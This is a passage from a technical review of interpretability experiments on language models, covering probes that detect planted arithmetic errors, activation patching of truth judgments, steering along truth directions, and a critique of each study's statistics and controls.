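| Wrong operator | For example, adding instead of multiplying | 0.930 to 1.000 |
| Wrong unit | For example, hours instead of minutes | 1.000 |
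| Wrong magnitude | The result is ten times too large | 1.000 |
| Wrong percentage | 100 − p instead of p | 0.987 to 1.000 |

This test rules out the possibility that the probe has only learned a separate signature for each type of error. The finding for off-by-one errors is the most informative, because a number that is 1 too high usually looks as ordinary as the right one. But all five types could still share a cue, such as results that rarely occur in correct solutions.

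The clean examples may also have raised the AUROCs. Goel and colleagues pooled them across the five splits, so the probe may have been tested on clean examples that it had already learned to score low in training. In a separate test, holding out whole problems barely changed the results, but a stricter test would hold out problems and error types together.

### Detecting an error and predicting a failure

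The same probes were near chance at predicting whether a planted error would make the final answer wrong, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.53. Goel and colleagues counted a failure when the model solved the clean version of a problem but not the version with the error. Neither a signal that lasted over several steps nor a high peak at one step predicted failure, though they had expected the lasting signal to predict it better.

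A probe trained to detect errors may give every planted error a high score, whether or not the model recovers. Its scores then wouldn't predict the outcome, but the hidden states could still contain that information, and a probe trained directly on failures might find it.

The test also had little data. The researchers report 258 responses per model under three conditions, which is 86 problems per condition. Qwen3-4B without extended reasoning solved 29.1% of the clean versions, or 25 problems, so there were at most 25 failures. With 25 failures and 61 other cases, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.07, and fewer failures would make it larger. The researchers' formula also counts a problem as a non-failure if the model gets both versions wrong. Most of the non-failures are therefore wrong answers too, so the AUROC doesn't measure how well the probe separates right final answers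 from wrong ones.

In another test, the model rewrote the previous step whenever the probe raised an alarm. This reduced the share of examples with an alarm from 96–100% to 32–39%, but on Qwen2.5-3B it corrected 21 wrong answers and made 16 right ones wrong. Sampling several continuations and keeping the one with the lowest probe score corrected only four answers but made only one wrong. Removing the planted error can't be enough, because the models solve only 23% to 31% of the clean problems.

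Goel and colleagues claim only that a probe can decode the error, not that the model uses the direction the probe found. Their tests changed the text, but testing whether the model uses that direction requires changing the hidden states.

### Activation patching, step by step

Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another. Marks and Tegmark used it to choose which hidden states to probe. Their prompt gives two statements with the correct verdicts, then ends with "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". The right verdict is FALSE, but replacing "Chicago" with "Toronto" makes it TRUE. The experiment has five steps:

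1. Run the model on the Toronto prompt and save the hidden state at every token and layer.
2. Run it on the Chicago prompt, but replace one hidden state with the saved one from the same token and layer.
3. Let the rest of the computation continue from the replaced state.
4. Record log P(TRUE) − log P(FALSE) for the next token.
5. Repeat this for every combination of token and layer.

A large increase in the recorded value means the copied state pushed the verdict towards TRUE. In LLaMA-2-13B, this happened for three groups of hidden states.

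| Token | Layers | What the hidden states probably carry |
|---|---|---|
| The city name | Early | Which city the statement is about |
| The last word of the statement and its full stop | Middle, up to layer 15 | Information about the whole statement |
| The end of the prompt | Late | The verdict |

The claim that truth information moves to the end of a statement comes from this result. Marks and Tegmark present it as a hypothesis, and patching alone can't confirm it, because a patch copies everything in the hidden state. The hidden state at the full stop in the Toronto prompt might encode only that the city is Toronto, with later layers comparing the city to the country.

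*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) reports similar behaviour for sentiment. In short stories about people's moods, patching the hidden states at only the two commas reduced the model's preference for the right answer about as much as patching those at the phrases before them. Commas don't express sentiment, so their hidden states must have carried information from those phrases.

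### Later tests of end-of-clause storage

Even in the original study, LLaMA-2-70B showed the pattern for statements about cities but not for statements about the meanings of Spanish words.

Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, tested the role of punctuation in three models that they had fine-tuned on short logic puzzles. Each puzzle consists of some facts and rules followed by a question. In one test, they set the hidden states of all full stops and question marks in a layer to zero, and judged those states necessary if accuracy collapsed. In the other, they kept only those states, set all the others to zero, and judged the punctuation states sufficient if accuracy stayed high.

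Punctuation was necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's 12 layers and in one of DeepSeek's 24, but in none of Gemma's. Most of the GPT-2 result came from the question mark. That is weak evidence that the model stores information at the end of a clause, because the question mark ends the puzzle and the model probably produces its answer from there. Full stops alone were necessary but not sufficient in GPT-2's first five layers. Zeroing is also a crude intervention, since a hidden state of all zeros wouldn't normally occur.

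Chauhan and colleagues also swapped two puzzles' hidden states at the first full stop, which is closer to what Marks and Tegmark did. DeepSeek's answer matched the other puzzle about 20% of the time when the swap was made at most layers, but about 60% of the time at layer 4. The effect also peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2, but was very small in Gemma. Full stops therefore seem to carry information about the preceding sentence in some models, at particular layers.

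Probes at the full stop also detect different things at different depths. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes there at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. Probes trained on statements about cities were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. But on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, so they almost always ranked false statements as more truthful than true ones. They were probably detecting whether the city and the country belong together. Probes from the middle layers handled both kinds of statement. For arithmetic, a usable truth direction appeared only in later layers.

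Single-layer patching gave a null result for a late-layer difference between right and wrong answers in LLaMA-2-13B and Mistral-7B (*How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, 2026). The paper notes that the difference might be spread over many components or sit somewhere the method couldn't detect. Such a null result is therefore weak evidence that a layer doesn't matter.

### Shifting hidden states along a probe's direction

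Patching replaces a whole hidden state. To test something narrower, Marks and Tegmark changed the hidden states only along a probe's direction. They took statements about Spanish words and shifted the states at the end of each statement, so that a false statement would look true to the probe. They measured the effect as

effect = (D_shifted − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

where D is the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE). If D is −0.6 for false statements, 0.4 for true ones and 0.25 for false ones after the shift, the effect is 0.85/1.0, or 0.85. An effect of 0 means that the shift did nothing, and 1 means that the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as genuinely true ones. The researchers also ran the test in the other direction.

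| Training text | How they found the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, with negations | Fitted probe | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities, with negations | Difference between averages | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Fitted probe | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference between averages | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

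The two city probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but in the smaller model their directions had very different effects on the output. A probe's accuracy therefore doesn't show how strongly its direction affects the model's output.

Compared with the original patches, these results are better evidence that hidden states at the end of a statement affect the verdict through something related to truth, though it may not be truth itself. The direction in the last row comes from text labelled only by how likely its final word was, and it still had a substantial effect. Truth and log probability have a correlation of 0.95 in the Spanish statements, so the test can't easily separate their effects. Repeating it on negated statements, where the correlation is negative, would be more informative.

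### Directions from the last five tokens

Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) compared token positions more directly in *From Directions to Cones*. They asked Qwen and Gemma models to answer "Yes" or "No" to simple factual statements. At each layer and each of the last five token positions, they trained a direction to produce "Yes" when added on false statements, produce "No" when removed on true ones, and leave unrelated responses nearly unchanged. They then counted how many correct answers became wrong.

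The final token consistently gave the strongest results, and the effect was largest between 60% and 75% of the way through the layers. A single direction switched 98.6% to 100% of the answers in all five models.

The paper defines removing a direction as removing it at every token and every layer, so the position seems to determine where the direction comes from, not where the intervention acts. The result therefore isn't good evidence that truth is stored at the final token. To find out where the model uses the information, the researchers would have to remove the same direction at one position at a time.

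The final token of the prompt is also where the model produces its answer, so a direction found there may represent "Yes" rather than truth. When the researchers allowed any word as an answer, the models sometimes gave "Sí" or "Nein", which suggests the direction isn't tied to one English word. It could still represent agreement in general. Asking whether each statement is false would help distinguish the two, because a truth direction should then push the model towards "No", while an agreement direction should still push it towards "Yes".

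Yu and colleagues also found sets of perpendicular directions that switch answers. Random combinations of five such directions switched 97.3% of the answers in Gemma-2-9B. Four of the five were perpendicular to the difference between the average true and false states. If the researchers measured the directions and that difference at the same token and layer, true and false statements have the same average score along each of the four. A probe that compared those averages would then find no difference, even though the four directions could change the verdict.

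*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains how patching along a direction can mislead. Suppose a hidden state has two entries. The first is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, but later layers ignore it. The second controls the output but is always 0 in normal use. True statements have the state (1, 0) and false ones (−1, 0). If a researcher patches a false statement along the diagonal direction (1, 1), its state becomes (0, 1). The second entry is no longer 0, so the output changes. The diagonal direction separates true from false statements and affects the output, but the model does not normally use it to convey whether a statement is true.

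### Breaking and repairing an answer

In the experiments so far, a model judges a statement that someone else wrote. Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, instead patched a model's own right and wrong answers. Qwen2.5-1.5B completed each of 61 prompts 20 times, and 27 of the prompts produced at least two right and two wrong completions. For example, the model sometimes correctly named Naypyidaw as the capital of Myanmar and sometimes named Yangon.

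For eight of these prompts, Akarlar copied a hidden state from a wrong run into a right one, or the reverse, at the first generated token, where the runs can first differ. He ran 24 trials per layer in each direction.

| | Right answer became wrong | Wrong answer became right |
|---|---|---|
| Best layer | 87.5% | 33.3% |
| Average over 28 layers | 68.5% | 16.0% |

Without any patch, new samples were right 10.4% of the time. Patching wrong runs with a hidden state from a right answer to a different prompt corrected 12.5% of them.

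The averages are more reliable than the results from the best layers. If every layer had the same true repair rate of 16%, the best of 28 would still reach 33.3% or more about 55% of the time by chance. The best rate for breaking answers would occur by chance about as often. When Akarlar repeated the patch at layer 20 in a later test, 58.3% of right answers became wrong, down from 87.5%.

The larger problem is that the test for breaking answers has no matching control. Akarlar compares the test's 68.5% success rate with the 10.4% of new samples that were right, but the relevant comparison is how often an answer becomes wrong without a harmful patch. Across the 27 prompts, 55% of the ordinary samples were wrong, and the share may be higher for the eight prompts that Akarlar patched, since so few of their new samples were right. Much of the 68.5% could therefore come from the model often answering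 these prompts wrongly anyway. Copying a state from one right run into another right run would provide a control.

Even a real asymmetry would have a simple explanation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes between patches that restore a behaviour and patches that disrupt it. The first kind tests whether a state is sufficient for the behaviour, and the second tests whether it is necessary. If a right answer requires three hidden states, corrupting any one of them makes the answer wrong, but when all three are corrupted, restoring only one doesn't correct it.

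Akarlar instead compares wrong answers to a basin that is easy to enter and hard to leave. The evidence is that the repair rate rose from 12.5% to 33.3% when the patch covered four generated tokens instead of one. But the share of right answers that became wrong also rose, from 58.3% to 75.0%. Both increases make sense if a longer patch simply copies more of the other answer.

In the same study, a probe on the last prompt token, before the response began, predicted how often each prompt led to a wrong answer, with a correlation of 0.776. Within the three largest categories of prompt, however, the correlations were −0.05, −0.20 and 0.45, and none was statistically significant. The probe was therefore mostly detecting the type of prompt, such as a question about something that doesn't exist.

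### Readable, causally effective and useful

Information is readable if a classifier can recover it from the hidden states. It is causally effective if changing it changes the output. It is useful for correction only if the change corrects wrong answers without breaking too many right ones.

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether errors could be corrected using information read from a model's hidden states. They used 400 patient messages, 144 of which described a medical hazard. Qwen2.5-7B recognised 65 of the hazards and missed 79. A linear probe on its hidden states separated hazardous from harmless messages with an AUROC of 0.982. The researchers then shifted the hidden states from the average for missed hazards towards the average for recognised ones.

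| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected (of 79) | Recognised hazards lost (of 65) |
|---|---|---|
| Shift at strength 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Shift at strength 10 | 19 | 4 |

A random direction at strength 1 corrected seven errors, more than the chosen direction did. At strength 10, the chosen direction clearly had some effect but left three-quarters of the errors in place. These counts cover only the hazardous messages, so they don't show how many harmless messages the shift would turn into false alarms.

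Basu and colleagues describe the gap between the probe and the output as a gap between knowledge and action. But part of the probe's success may come from differences in who wrote the messages. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous messages, while real patients wrote 188 of the 256 harmless ones. A classifier that used only authorship would have an AUROC of 0.83. The steering direction also had a cosine similarity of only 0.50 with the direction that separates hazardous from harmless messages, so the experiment didn't test whether strengthening the exact signal the probe detected would help.

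In preliminary work, Akarlar similarly found that a probe identified wrong answers with about 80% accuracy, but removing the probe's direction during generation didn't prevent those errors. A steering test by Roy and colleagues also failed.

The timing of an intervention also matters for correcting errors. Changing the hidden state at "Sydney" can affect only the text that follows, perhaps by making the model correct itself. To stop the model from writing "Sydney", a researcher has to change an earlier state, such as the one at "is", so that "Canberra" becomes more probable as the next word. The direction that marks "Sydney" as wrong once it has appeared may have no effect at that earlier position.
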